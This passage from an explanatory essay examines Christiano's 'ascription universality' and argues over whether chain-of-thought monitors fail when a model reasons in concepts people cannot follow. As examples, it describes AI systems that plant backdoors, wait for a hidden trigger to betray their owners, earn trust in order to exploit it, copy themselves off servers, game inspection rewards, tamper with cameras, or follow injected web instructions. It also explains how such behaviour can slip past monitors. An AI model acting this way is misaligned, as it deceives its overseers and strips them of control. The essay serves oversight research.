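The observer cannot pass the test by staying ignorant, because the equation has to hold after the observer receives any nice information about either set of beliefs. An engineer who trusts the overseer now but would stop after learning what the agent believes does not satisfy it. The definition protects less against mistakes in the engineer's own reasoning. If the overseer's arguments are invalid but would convince the engineer under all circumstances, the equation can hold while the overseer is wrong.

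Among a very large number of computations, one may also defeat the overseer by chance, and someone who searched through them all might pick that one. Christiano addresses this by treating the search as part of C, so the overseer has to match what the whole process knows.

### An overseer that grows with the machine

No single overseer can dominate every computation, because for any overseer, some computations have worked out more. Christiano therefore lets the overseer depend on the computation C and writes it as A[C]. In his idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. In the practical version, the overseer can also use C itself as a hint. For example, if C is the training of a neural network, the overseer might have access to the network's weights and activations throughout.

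A family of overseers A[·] is ascription universal, from the viewpoint of E and in a given language, if, for every computation C, the beliefs A[C] states in that language dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C.

An overseer with unlimited resources would be of little practical use, so Christiano wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. When a commenter asked how much more, he said he was aiming for results in which an overseer with a budget of *kn* dominates a computation with a budget of *n*, where *k* is a constant greater than 1. The overseer's budget would then grow in proportion to the machine's. If *k* is 3, a machine that uses a million steps needs an overseer that uses three million.

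A comment on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* challenges this assumption. Running a program can take much less computation than finding out how it works, which may involve untangling convoluted algorithms and developing new theory to explain them. If the number of steps needed to understand a machine grew with the square of the number it used, a machine that used a million steps would need an overseer that used a trillion. Another comment suggests that the overseer could treat any computation it can't understand within a set number of steps as a problem. This would limit the overseer's computation, but it brings back the rule that Christiano rejected for the particle accelerator.

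### Trusting a program on its record

The definition seems at first to require very little of an overseer faced with a heuristic it doesn't understand. The overseer only has to match the heuristic if the observer has reason to trust it, and in that case the overseer can presumably just use it.

Christiano responded by considering a computation that starts with a set of labelled images, searches through simple programs until it finds one that predicts the labels well, and runs that program on a new image. Even if nobody knows why the program works, its success on the labelled images is a good reason to expect it to be right about the new one, so the observer trusts the program and the overseer cannot ignore it.

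Copying the program's answer is not enough either. To reach the label "dog", the program may detect a curve that is common in pictures of dogs, and a more sophisticated program might deduce a great deal about the scene. A reasonable method could attribute beliefs about all of this to the program. The program's track record supports those intermediate beliefs too, at least in some respects, so the overseer has to know what they imply about the image. To know this, the overseer must connect the program's internal quantities with things it can describe in its own language.

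*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argues that this may be impossible for some kinds of intuition. HCH is Christiano's name for an imagined hierarchy of people who each answer a question by passing parts of it to others. Srinivasa Ramanujan was an Indian mathematician who produced nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations, often in sudden flashes of insight. Asked how he had solved a puzzle, he said that he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem, and that the fraction then came to his mind. Other mathematicians have since proved almost all of his claims, but according to the essay, nobody is known to have reasoned in his style. A hierarchy of people who break problems into explicit verbal steps might therefore be able to check his results but not reproduce the intuition behind them.

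Christiano replied that a universal overseer doesn't have to reproduce Ramanujan's intuition and may use it simply because it works. If Ramanujan's claims keep passing checks, the overseer can conclude that his intuition produces true statements and apply that conclusion to a new claim that nobody can check yet. This works only if "he is right" is initially more plausible than "he is right only when someone can check", because his record fits both equally well.

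The harder case is a process that knows something its record does not reveal. For example, it might produce true statements to earn people's trust so that it could exploit that trust later. Every successful check would then make the overseer more confident, even though the process's own beliefs would give good reason for alarm, so the overseer would have to discover the plan itself.

Christiano's standard therefore requires an overseer to know the facts a computation has learned, but not to understand the computation completely. He said, for example, that linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data, probably doesn't know anything that its user doesn't, although it is much quicker than choosing the line by hand. A person can safely rely on it without following the arithmetic.

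### What universality would buy

Suppose a machine proposes a design for a new computer and hides a backdoor in it that would let an attacker take control. Christiano wrote in the discussion below *Towards formalizing universality* that if the backdoor will actually work, a universal overseer will know about it. Because the machine has worked to find a flaw it can exploit, a reasonable method would ascribe to it the belief that the flaw is there. If the machine's internal calculations put the probability that an attacker could take over the computer at 0.95 and the overseer puts it at 0.02, an engineer who sees both numbers will suspect that the machine has found something the overseer missed. The overseer then fails the test, which requires it to take into account whatever justifies the 0.95.

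The same reasoning covers a machine that plans to exploit a predictable weakness in the overseer, such as a habit of overlooking a certain kind of consequence. Because the machine knows about the weakness, the overseer would too. Christiano left open the possibility that some tricks would succeed. A machine might make an assumption that the overseer considers silly and turn out to be right, but nobody would have had reason to expect this in advance.

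Universality would also solve the reward problem that started the inquiry. Let U(a) be the true value of action *a*, within fixed limits, and let the overseer reward each action with its own estimate, E₁[U(a)]. If the agent prefers action *a* to action *b* because *a* earns more, then E₁[U(a) − U(b)] is greater than zero. With this fact as Φ and U(a) − U(b) as X, the right-hand side of the equation is positive. The left-hand side must be too, so the observer also expects *a* to be the better action. In the security example, disabling the alarms would no longer earn a high reward, because the overseer would know they had been disabled.

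The argument assumes that the agent chooses whatever the overseer would reward, which may stop being true after training. An agent could behave perfectly until it sees the factors of a number that nobody has yet been able to factor, and then act against its owners. During training it may have no plan to do this, only a rule that has never been triggered, so there may be no belief for the overseer to match.

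Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, raised a related difficulty. If the system searched for ways to betray the overseer, that search would count as part of what it knows. But training might store the results of such a search in the network's weights as a kind of lookup table, and few people would ascribe beliefs to a table. Hubinger did not think this was necessarily hard to fix, since a good definition could also count the beliefs of any system that helped create the one in question. The overseer would then have to match the knowledge in both the whole training process and the finished agent.

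### A preliminary definition

Hubinger also described universality as a form of honesty, which a system has if its explicit beliefs contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. The two definitions can give different results. Arguably, the only belief we can ascribe to an automatic streetlight is whether it is dark, and the light shows this by being on or off. The streetlight therefore seems to pass Hubinger's test, but it has too little information to oversee anything. Christiano acknowledged the difference but still thought Hubinger's approach was probably better in the long run.

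Christiano chose the awkward name "ascription universality" partly to signal that this was "a preliminary definition" and partly to save better names for better definitions. He would have preferred a definition that referred directly to justified belief and did not depend on an observer, but he saw no way to produce one. He noted that philosophers had worked on very similar questions without making enough progress.

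For this reason, the essay is more useful as a statement of an open problem than as a solution. The problem is to define what it would mean to understand everything a computation has worked out, and to find an overseer that can do so with modest extra resources. Repairing the equation for the coin and the two boxes would state the problem better but would not show that such an overseer exists. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about machines that deliberately design better methods of reasoning, because an overseer could learn the machine's reasons for trusting the new method. He was much more worried about opaque computations that "just work".

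## Christiano's example of a heuristic that works without a human explanation

*Towards formalizing universality* describes three imaginary forecasting programs to show what such an opaque computation might look like. As with the image classifier, a computer searches for a program, *f*, that answers past questions correctly, then uses it on new ones. The search selects only for accuracy, so *f* could work in any way. Two of Christiano's versions of *f* use methods of reasoning that people already understand. The third fills in a table of numbers by a rule whose success is much harder to explain.

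### Deduction and simulation

One familiar program makes a short series of deductions from facts about the situation and general premises, such as the rules of poker or the claim that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. It then gives an answer consistent with everything it has deduced.

An overseer who can see the past questions has a straightforward way to learn what this program has worked out. The overseer follows the deductions, finds that the premises made the known answers likely, and uses Bayes' rule to conclude that the premises are probably true. Bayes' rule raises the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to how strongly it predicted what happened. For example, if each of 20 yes-or-no outcomes had a 90% chance under the premises and all 20 occurred, that record is about 127,000 times as likely under the premises as it would be if each outcome were a coin toss.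 The overseer can then repeat the deductions for a new question and reach every conclusion the program reached.

The other familiar program models a physical situation, calculates how it will develop, and reads the answer off the result. The overseer can test the program's laws of motion against past answers in the same way. But a simulation can contain much more information than the answer it gives. Christiano imagined one that tracks every atom in a room with two people, Alice and Bob. The positions of the atoms may determine whether Alice is about to leave, but an overseer who knows only the positions must first work out which atoms make up Alice.

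A proposed correspondence of this kind, called a bridging hypothesis, links the internal quantities of a computation to facts that people have words for. The overseer can test it by checking whether it explains anything new. If a certain cluster of atoms is Alice's hand, it should stay attached to an arm and close around a door handle when she leaves. Christiano hoped that finding the right correspondence would not be much harder than finding the physics. The search selected that physics because it answered questions about people and objects, so it must already encode part of the correspondence.

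He added that a deductive program could also use alien concepts, in which case an overseer would need bridging hypotheses for it too. Every step of such a program could be valid by ordinary logic even if its premises were about things nobody has named.

### The matrix rule

The alien program always makes the same kind of forecast, such as the chance that the stock market will go up today. It works with a list of statements that may be true or false, including the one it has to forecast. It fills in a matrix, a square table of numbers with one row and one column for each statement. The entry where one statement's row meets another's column represents the chance that both are true. Each diagonal entry, where a statement's row meets its own column, represents the chance that the statement is true. After filling in the whole matrix, the program outputs the diagonal entry for the statement it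 has to forecast.

The probabilities must be consistent with each other, and Christiano gave three examples of the constraints, including the following two. If the program has been told that statement A is true, the probability that A and B are both true must equal the probability of B. If A and B together imply C, the probability that A and B are both true cannot exceed the probability that A and C are both true.

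The last constraint is that the matrix must be positive semidefinite. Each statement gets a weight, which may be positive or negative, and each entry is multiplied by the weights of its row and column. The matrix is positive semidefinite if these products never add up to a negative total, whatever the weights. Any real table of chances passes. If a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the total is the average of the square of their weighted sum, which cannot be negative. A table that gave two statements a 10% chance each but a 50% chance of both being true would fail, because weights of 1 and −1 give a total of 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.8.

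Many matrices usually meet all the constraints, and the program picks the one with the largest log determinant. The determinant is a single number that anyone can calculate from the matrix's entries. In a matrix of this kind, it grows as the statements become more uncertain and harder to predict from one another, and it falls to zero if one row is a weighted sum of the others. Taking the logarithm does not change which matrix has the largest determinant, but it makes that matrix easier for a computer to find.

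The simplest case has two rows, one for a statement T that is always true and one for an uncertain statement with chance *p*. The determinant is *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 1/2. The program therefore gives an even chance to a statement it has no information about.

### A translation that works once

A slightly larger case shows how an overseer could misread the rule. (The example is not Christiano's.) Let X be "it is raining" and Y be "the street is wet", and assume that rain always wets the street, so X implies Y. If X has chance *p* and Y has chance *q*, the chance that both are true is simply *p*. The matrix is:

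| | T | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | *p* | *q* |
| **X** | *p* | *p* | *p* |
| **Y** | *q* | *p* | *q* |

Its determinant is *p*(1 − *q*)(*q* − *p*). The factors are the probabilities of the three situations the implication allows: rain with a wet street (*p*), a dry street (1 − *q*), and a wet street without rain (*q* − *p*). They add up to 1, and the product of three positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. The program therefore sets each factor to 1/3, which gives *p* = 1/3 and *q* = 2/3.

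Someone could get the same answer by listing the consistent possibilities and treating them as equally likely. This is a natural translation of what the program does, and the familiar justification for it is that someone with no reason to favour one possibility should treat them all alike.

Now add Z, "the roof is wet", which rain also implies. If it is raining, the street and the roof are both wet. If it isn't, each may be wet or dry, which gives four more possibilities. Counting all five possibilities equally gives rain a 1/5 chance.

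The program instead gives rain a chance of 4/16 and each of the four rainless possibilities a chance of 3/16. For any given *p*, the determinant is largest when the street and the roof are each wet on half of the rainless days, independently of each other. It then equals *p*(1 − *p*)³/16, which is largest at *p* = 1/4.

The gap widens as the number of things that rain wets grows. With *n* such things, counting gives rain a chance of 1/(2ⁿ + 1) and the program gives it 1/(*n* + 2).

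| Listed consequences of rain | Chance of rain by counting | Chance of rain by the matrix rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 1/12 |

Neither column is inherently correct, since how often it rains depends on the weather. An overseer who tested the counting translation only on single implications would find a perfect match, but with ten consequences the translation would understate the program's estimate by a factor of about 85.

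### The argument people have for the rule

A better account of the matrix rule is based on entropy, which measures how much uncertainty a set of beliefs leaves. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. A common recommendation is to choose the beliefs with the most entropy that fit what you know, because they assume the least. If you know only which possibilities are consistent, this means treating them as equally likely. This is difficult because the number of possibilities can double with each new statement. Fifty unrelated statements have more than a quadrillion combinations of true and false.

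The log determinant can stand in for the entropy and takes less computation. Wainwright and Jordan, in *Semidefinite relaxations for approximate inference on graphs with cycles* (2003), used it in a real method of nearly the same form as Christiano's example, to estimate the probabilities of many variables that influence one another. Their argument starts from the fact that the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, has the most entropy of all distributions with the same variances and covariances. Its entropy is half the log determinant of the covariance matrix plus a constant, so this quantity is an upper limit on the entropy of any distribution with the same covariance matrix. True-or-false variables do not follow a smooth curve, so Wainwright and Jordan first spread each value evenly over an interval. This leaves the entropy unchanged and adds a small constant to some entries of the matrix.

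The rule looks for beliefs whose entropy has a high upper bound. The aim is for the entropy itself to be high too, but the bound can be well above the true value. *Variational Inference on the Boolean Hypercube with the Quantum Entropy* (2024) points out that the two differ even when the variables are independent. For fair coins, the true entropy is one bit per coin and the bound is about 1.25 bits. In the example with the street and the roof, giving every possibility equal weight leaves 2.32 bits of uncertainty and the program's answer leaves 2.31, so the rule does not quite find the beliefs that assume the least.

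The heuristic can still work well. Wainwright and Jordan tested their log-determinant method on random problems with 16 variables, few enough that they could calculate the exact probabilities for comparison. They ran 100 trials in each of 12 conditions and counted only those in which a standard method, used for comparison, settled on an answer. The log-determinant method had the lower median error in nine conditions. Its average error per variable was at most 0.13 in any trial, while the standard method's reached 0.94. Wainwright and Jordan had no theorem that guaranteed this accuracy, and said that they still needed to better understand how their method's two approximations interact. Christiano also doubted that simple theorems would explain why his own version works.

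### Why an overseer might not have the argument

Christiano chose the matrix rule partly because people can give some argument for it. He then asked how an overseer could manage without such an argument, because he thought even an overseer who met his requirement could not rely on having one. He gave three reasons.

Finding out why *f* works may be much harder than finding *f*. The search tests programs against past answers and stops when one does well, so it produces a program and a track record but no explanation. Scrambled programs are an extreme case. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that it still runs, but nobody can learn anything from its code in a practical amount of time except what it outputs for each input. An overseer given a scrambled version of the matrix program could confirm its forecasts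 for years without discovering that it calculates a determinant. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano leads, hopes to avoid this problem by recording a network's structure as training creates it, instead of studying only the finished network.

An argument that people can follow may also be far longer than the rule it supports. The matrix rule takes a sentence to state, but a reader without any mathematics would need a course in probability to follow the reasoning about entropy. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) gives an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The rules take about 200 bits to write down, but the explanation for a regularity on the grid might be the behaviour of one pattern of 250 cells. An explanation can be larger than the rules by any amount.

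ARC argued that a large explanation is not always hard to find. For example, gliders are small patterns that travel across the Game of Life grid. They can cause a noticeable regularity only if they often form by chance, so a search that does as much computing as the simulation should find them. This helps an automated search more than a human reader. For GPT-3, an early large language model with 175 billion parameters, ARC considered an explanation with up to 175 billion parameters of its own, which a computer might conceivably find but no person could understand. ARC expected that finding an explanation people can understand would be much harder than finding any explanation.

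Christiano's remaining reason is that many good rules may have no argument of this kind. He used the matrix rule as an analogy for them. A human judge who had never heard of entropy and had to decide from the record alone whether to trust the program would be in much the same position as a judge of a rule that nobody could explain. The matrix rule has at least a partial explanation, so the example does not show that inexplicable rules exist.

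Christiano has since become more confident that explanations exist. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that it is "very likely to be true" that machine learning systems can in principle be explained as well as other computations. He argues that when a simulation of billiard balls or a search algorithm has done something surprising, people have eventually understood why in essentially every case. But he thinks it more likely than not that explaining such a phenomenon is much harder than finding it. By his estimate, the first of his 2019 reasons is therefore probably still a serious obstacle.

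The newer view is compatible with the older one because "explanation" means something different in each. In 2019 Christiano meant clean arguments that people can understand. ARC is looking for a mathematical account from which a computer can predict a network's behaviour, and such an account could be as unreadable as the network. ARC has also produced little support so far for the general claim that surprising behaviour always has a structural reason. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher, says ARC does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type".

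Analyzing the program could not fully explain its success, because how well the matrix rule forecasts the stock market depends partly on how the market behaves, and people can learn that only by observing the market.

### Working out what the rows mean

An overseer who doesn't have the argument has to learn from the program's record that the rule works. Christiano thought this would be relatively easy for the forecasts, but the rest of the matrix is harder. For 1,000 statements, the matrix contains 1,000 individual chances and 499,500 chances of pairs, and the record directly tests only one of these numbers. The overseer needs the others too, because a reasonable method could treat all of them as the program's beliefs.

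The rows also have no labels. The small matrix for rain and the wet street has entries of 1, 1/3 and 2/3. From these numbers alone, an overseer could tell that the second statement implies the third, because the chance that both are true equals the chance of the second alone. "It is raining" and "the street is wet" fit this pattern, but so do "the street is dry" and "it is not raining", since a dry street implies no rain and their chances are also 1/3 and 2/3.

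The overseer can choose between these readings by watching how the matrix changes when the program receives new information, but not by studying the matrix more closely. If the program learns that it is raining, the probability of the second statement should rise to 1 under the first reading and fall to 0 under the second reading. With a thousand unlabelled rows, there are far more possible readings to test. Christiano believed that searching through them was the only way to connect the rows to the world. As with the simulated room, he could only hope that this search would not be much harder than the search that found the program.

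### One explanation for two facts

Christiano then asked whether a careful Bayesian would settle on the right labels and trust the whole matrix. A Bayesian here is a reasoner who gives every hypothesis a starting probability, higher for simpler ones, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

The plain claim "*f* makes good predictions" starts with a low probability because *f* takes a lot of detail to specify. If each yes-or-no choice halves that starting probability, the record of 20 correct predictions described earlier would offset only about 17 choices. The Bayesian therefore has reason to look for a simpler hypothesis that accounts for the same record.

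Labels can provide one. They let the Bayesian derive the constraints on the matrix from things it already knows, for example that rain wets streets, instead of treating every constraint as an arbitrary rule about numbers. Christiano hoped that the labelled description would be simpler exactly when people would agree, on reflection, that the labelled matrix captures reality.

The Bayesian still has to explain why the program succeeds, and Christiano compared two explanations. One is that taking the constraints from the labels and maximising the log determinant happens to produce good forecasts. The other is that real situations tend to have matrices with high log determinants under those labels.

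On the first account, the matrix is consistent with the facts about rain and streets and also forecasts well, but the two are unrelated. The second account explains both by saying that the matrix describes the real situation. Christiano hoped that this explanation would be simpler than two unrelated claims, and that a Bayesian would therefore prefer it. A Bayesian who accepts it has reason to trust the entries that nobody has checked, whereas the first account gives little support to anything beyond the forecast.

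The rain example is a problem for the second account. The rule gives rain a 1/3 chance when the list contains one thing that rain wets and a 1/12 chance when it contains ten. The weather is the same in both cases, so the rule cannot describe it accurately for every list of statements. At most, the second account could be true for well-chosen lists, and the Bayesian would need to explain what makes a list well chosen. Christiano did allow for partial trust, hoping that if people were unsure whether the matrix captured reality, the Bayesian would end up unsure as well.

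Christiano called his discussion of the two accounts "pretty speculative" and his discussion of all the example programs "extremely informal". He had no formal theory of Bayesian reasoning that really applied to the problem, and relied on his intuitions about how a reasonable Bayesian should behave. Those intuitions still made him much more optimistic that such a reasoner could learn what the matrix program had worked out.

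The argument therefore depends on three hopes: that the search for labels is practical, that the true labels give the simplest description, and that the account with a single cause is simpler than its rival. If any of these fails, the overseer may still know that the forecasts are reliable, but it will not know what else the program has inferred.

### A program that designs another program

In all of these cases the reason to trust *f* is its record. Christiano also considered methods that people trust for other reasons. Programmers often rely on new code after only modest testing, because they understand why it should work and are mainly checking for slips. People can trust an automated mathematician without a long record of success if it accepts only proofs that pass a proof checker. Similarly, a powerful AI agent might begin with strategies that succeeded in training and later reason its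 way to new ones, with little or no testing.

An overseer can't use statistics to judge a method with no track record, but Christiano thought it had an even more direct approach. Suppose *f* designs a new reasoning process, *g*. An outsider trusts *g* only because they trust *f*, and *f* has grounds for expecting *g* to work. An overseer that knows everything *f* knows also knows those grounds. It can use that knowledge to study *g*, so it starts from a better position than it had when it began studying *f*. If *g* designs another process, the overseer can repeat the procedure.

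The matrix rule would be much less troubling if it had arisen this way. If *f* had derived the rule from the argument about entropy, the overseer could learn that argument from *f* instead of reconstructing it from the forecasts. But this approach works only if the overseer can already match *f*. If *f* is also an opaque program found by search, the overseer has the original problem again, now with *f*. The overseer also gains little if *f* relies on *g* only because *g* did well in tests.

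This is the kind of deliberate design that made Christiano tentatively optimistic in 2019. He worried more about opaque computations, and that worry covered all three programs that came out of a search, including the ones that deduce and simulate. He doubted that any of the overseers he had proposed, such as a debate in front of a human judge, would meet his requirement without additional mechanisms. Even if one of them would succeed with unlimited computing power, he expected a practical version to require further ideas. In *Returning to ARC* he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which include finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

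## The argument that a faithful but untranslatable chain of thought defeats monitoring

An overseer of the matrix program might learn that its forecasts are reliable without learning what else it has inferred. A monitor could end up in the same position with a chain of thought that rests on concepts it does not have. Schulz treats this as one way his safety case could fail, but does not set the argument out step by step. It has four premises:

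1. A monitor catches misbehaviour by recognising the reasons for it.
2. Steps that no expert can follow may contain the reasons that decide an action.
3. The steps that the monitor can follow do not reveal those reasons.
4. Checking the action and its results does not make up for this.

If all four are true, a monitor can read an accurate record of reasoning that leads to harm and find nothing wrong with it. Finding nothing wrong would then be poor evidence of safety, even though the model concealed nothing.

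Suppose an engineer asks a model to choose a protective coating for the steel cables of a bridge, and its chain of thought (invented here) contains this passage:

> Both coatings pass the salt test, and B costs a third less. A sits level with the steel and B leans, but a lean only spreads on a loud base, and this base is quiet. I recommend B.

Suppose also that "leans", "loud" and "quiet" stand for properties that help the model predict how coatings behave, and that its choices usually turn out better than the engineers'. When the engineers ask what the words mean, the model gives the clearest explanation it can, but materials scientists still cannot follow it. This time the model is wrong, and coating B cracks after nine winters. The monitor had read every step that led to the decision, but it understood only the comparison of prices and test results, which was sensible.

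### What a clean reading is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much the monitor loses. Suppose 1 chain of thought in 1,000 leads to a harmful action, and the monitor misses 5% of the harmful chains and never flags a harmless one. Out of a million chains, 1,000 are harmful. The monitor catches 950 of them and passes the other 50, along with all 999,000 harmless ones. A chain it passes therefore has a 50 in 999,050 chance of being harmful, or about 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 without a monitor.

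Now suppose that half of the harmful chains depend on steps the monitor cannot follow, and that it passes all of these. It misses those 500 and, as before, 5% of the other 500, or 525 chains. The chance of harm after a clean reading rises to about 1 in 1,900.

Let *h* be the share of chains of thought that are harmful, *m* the monitor's miss rate on harmful chains it can follow, and *a* the share of harmful chains that depend on steps it cannot follow. If *h* is small, the chance that a chain is harmful after the monitor finds nothing wrong is about *h*(*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*).

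| Harmful chains that turn on steps the monitor cannot follow | Harmful chains missed, per million chains | Chance of harm after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1% | 59.5 | 1 in 16,800 |
| 10% | 145 | 1 in 6,900 |
| 50% | 525 | 1 in 1,900 |
| All | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Making the monitor better at reading ordinary text would hardly reduce the risk. In the 50% row, a monitor that caught every harmful chain of thought it could follow would lower the chance of harm only from 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 2,000.

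The developer might not know which row applies. If researchers test the monitor on misbehaviour that they designed and understand, they will measure a 5% miss rate in every row. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) calls for measuring the limits of chain-of-thought monitoring under realistic conditions before anyone relies on it for oversight, but notes that the monitoring of genuinely harmful behaviour is difficult to study directly. Alien reasoning makes this harder, because researchers can count the harmful chains a monitor missed only if they have another way to tell which chains were harmful.

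### Recognising the reasons for an action

The premise that monitors work by recognising reasons fits the two uses of monitoring that Schulz describes. A developer can monitor a deployed model and block it when it expresses thoughts that point to a bad goal, or can search its chains of thought for such tendencies before release. Schulz observes that in both cases the developer treats the absence of certain thoughts from the text as strong evidence that the model does not have them.

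A model's reasons matter most when its action looks ordinary. Korbak and colleagues quote a model that wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A bank transfer is harmless if the account's owner asked for it, so a monitor that saw only the transfer might have no reason to object. A monitor that also read the model's explanation could tell that a stranger had taken control of the model by planting instructions on a web page.

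A monitor could also learn which patterns of text tend to come before harm, without understanding any of them. After enough cables had failed, someone might notice that the model had described most of their coatings as "leaning on a quiet base". This would be an exception to the premise, but it requires a record of failures that people have recognised as such. It could work for a common fault in coatings, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

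### An intention to deceive might still be readable

The alien steps in a chain of thought may not contain the reasons a monitor is meant to catch. Schulz's test for alien reasoning requires the steps to improve the model's performance, so they must affect what it does. But they could all be about metallurgy, with any reasoning about honesty or harm written in plain English.

This is quite likely when a model plans to deceive someone, because deceiving people involves thinking about them. A model with an incomprehensible theory of corrosion would still have to consider who inspects the bridge and when. If it wrote "the inspectors won't look under the coating until year ten, and the contract ends in year eight", a monitor could raise the alarm without understanding the theory.

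Schulz's safety case takes advantage of this. It requires a monitor only to catch any reasoning that would enable a particular catastrophe, not to understand everything the model writes. His example is a model that copies itself off its developer's servers. A plan to do this would presumably involve passwords, network addresses and logs, all of which people understand. This part of the safety case would still hold if the model reasoned about coatings in alien terms, provided it could not plan its escape that way too.

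That is harder to rule out for a model that has learned from rewards. Suppose training rewards a model whenever its work passes inspection. Coatings that last and coatings whose faults nobody finds earn the same reward, so the model might learn a single concept that covers both. "Quiet" could then mean, roughly, that nothing will go wrong that anyone will notice. The model would be exploiting the inspectors' blind spots without ever mentioning inspectors in its chain of thought. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that an AI's thinking is organised around distinctions unavailable to people. It separates this from scientific hypotheses that people would be unlikely to think of but could evaluate once stated. A monitor can judge such a hypothesis if the model writes it down, so only concepts that people cannot grasp support the argument.

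A plan can also cause harm that nobody intended. In the bridge example, the model may simply have been wrong about coating B. A monitor that looked for bad intentions would correctly find none, and the cables would still crack. To prevent this, the monitor would have to notice the error, which it cannot do if it doesn't understand the reasoning. But monitors may not be good at finding errors even in reasoning they can read. Li and colleagues' jury of AI models missed most of the incorrect security analyses it read, although they were in ordinary technical English. Alien concepts would therefore do less damage to a monitor that looks for mistakes than to one that looks for bad intentions, because it would already be missing many mistakes.

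### What the readable steps and the results reveal

People can usually understand the beginning and end of a chain of thought, even if they can't understand the middle. The model starts from a request that a person wrote, and it finishes with something that people or their computers can act on, such as an order for coating B. If the model had then cancelled the bridge's inspections, the monitor could have objected without understanding why. Alien steps are therefore most dangerous when the goal and the action both look acceptable and only the connection between them is wrong.

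In some fields, people can then ignore the reasoning and check the result. A proof checker tests whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, regardless of how the prover found the proof. Engineers can test a faster sorting program by comparing its output on millions of lists with that of a slower program they trust. If a model produced a proof or program through alien reasoning, its users would lose an explanation but could still be confident in the result.

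Other results are much harder to check. The salt test takes weeks and the cables have to last for decades, so nobody can wait for the real result before choosing a coating. Tests can also measure the wrong thing, as when a model returns the expected answers for the four dates that a test covers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more general version of this problem. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then has a computer search for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions could tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The developer might watch the recordings for years and see only success, even though the prediction model in some sense contains the information that the cameras were tampered with.

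Results also arrive after the action, which is too late if the harm is permanent. One of the main advantages of reading a model's reasoning is that it can reveal a problem in time to block the action. Korbak has said that if models did not reason in readable language, people could supervise them only by their behaviour and would have no insight into their goals, beliefs or plans.

Korbak and colleagues recommend several layers of monitoring, hoping they will fail for different reasons. Alien reasoning could make two layers, checking the model's reasoning and checking its output, fail together. If experts cannot follow how a model chose a coating because its understanding of materials is so far beyond theirs, they will probably also struggle to judge the coating itself. Mathematics is an exception, because a proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check.

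The premise about results is therefore false for formal proofs but often true for bridges. The argument as a whole is strongest where the harm is delayed, hidden or irreversible and does not depend on a plan to deceive anyone.

### Refusing whatever the monitor cannot follow

This argument assumes that the monitor approves steps it does not understand. But someone who reads "a lean only spreads on a loud base" can tell that they don't understand it. A monitor could therefore have a separate verdict of "not understood", and the developer's system could block chains of thought that receive it along with the harmful ones. Ajeya Cotra recommended a similar rule in an interview with 80,000 Hours. One AI would make plans and another would carry them out, and the planner could hand over only plans that make sense to people.

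This is the best reply to the argument, and it works very well on the invented numbers. As before, half of the 1,000 harmful chains depend on steps that the monitor cannot follow. Suppose that 1% of the harmless chains also contain such steps. The monitor refuses 500 harmful chains and 9,990 harmless ones because it cannot follow them. It passes 989,035 chains, of which 25 are harmful, or about 1 in 40,000. A chain that passes is half as likely to be harmful as it was when there was no alien reasoning, because the monitor blocks all the alien chains and still misses 5% of the other harmful ones.

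A monitor that refuses work it cannot follow loses the benefits of that work. In the particle accelerator dilemma that Christiano described in 2018, physicists must either approve a design whose justification they cannot follow or give up everything that the AI could do only through such reasoning. Christiano thought this dilemma could arise before AI surpasses people at everything, because AI abilities are uneven. A system could understand accelerators far better than any physicist while remaining worse than people at many other things.

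The refusals would also block some of the model's most valuable work. By Schulz's test, reasoning counts as alien only if the model does worse without it. A hospital that rejected every treatment plan its doctors could not follow would miss out whenever the model had found a treatment better than the standard one.

With more capable helpers, the overseer might be able to approve the accelerator later, but it would still be refusing the agent's newest ideas. When a commenter raised a similar possibility, Christiano replied that the overseer might not understand the action until the agent had also become much more capable. By then there would be more sophisticated actions that work for reasons even harder to discover.

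Competition makes it harder to accept the loss. In the 2018 interview, Christiano said that competitive pressure to develop AI was in some sense the only reason there was a problem, because people cannot go slowly if others do not. If one company refuses every accelerator it does not understand and its rival does not, the refusal may only mean that the rival builds them first.

### When steps that nobody can follow become common

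Refusal also becomes less informative as alien reasoning becomes more common in harmless work. In the next table, the number of harmful chains that depend on alien steps stays at 500, and only the number of harmless chains containing such steps changes.

| Harmless chains with steps the monitor cannot follow | Harmless chains refused, per million chains | Share of refused chains that are harmful |
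|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 in 3 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 1 in 21 |
| 10% | 99,900 | 1 in 200 |
| 50% | 499,500 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the top row, an incomprehensible step is a strong warning sign. In the bottom row, the refused chains are no more likely to be harmful than chains picked at random, and the developer discards half of the model's work. The chains that the monitor passes are still safer than average, so the policy protects people as long as the developer is willing to lose that work.

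Developers usually send doubtful cases to a person, but this doesn't help if human experts cannot follow the reasoning either. It is easier to have the model try again. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if it is easy to get another answer from the model. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of containing alien steps, the model would need two attempts on average to produce one without them. At 99%, it would need 100. But the attempts are independent only if the model could have solved the problem in a familiar way. If no familiar method leads to a working accelerator, more attempts won't produce a design that is both good and comprehensible.

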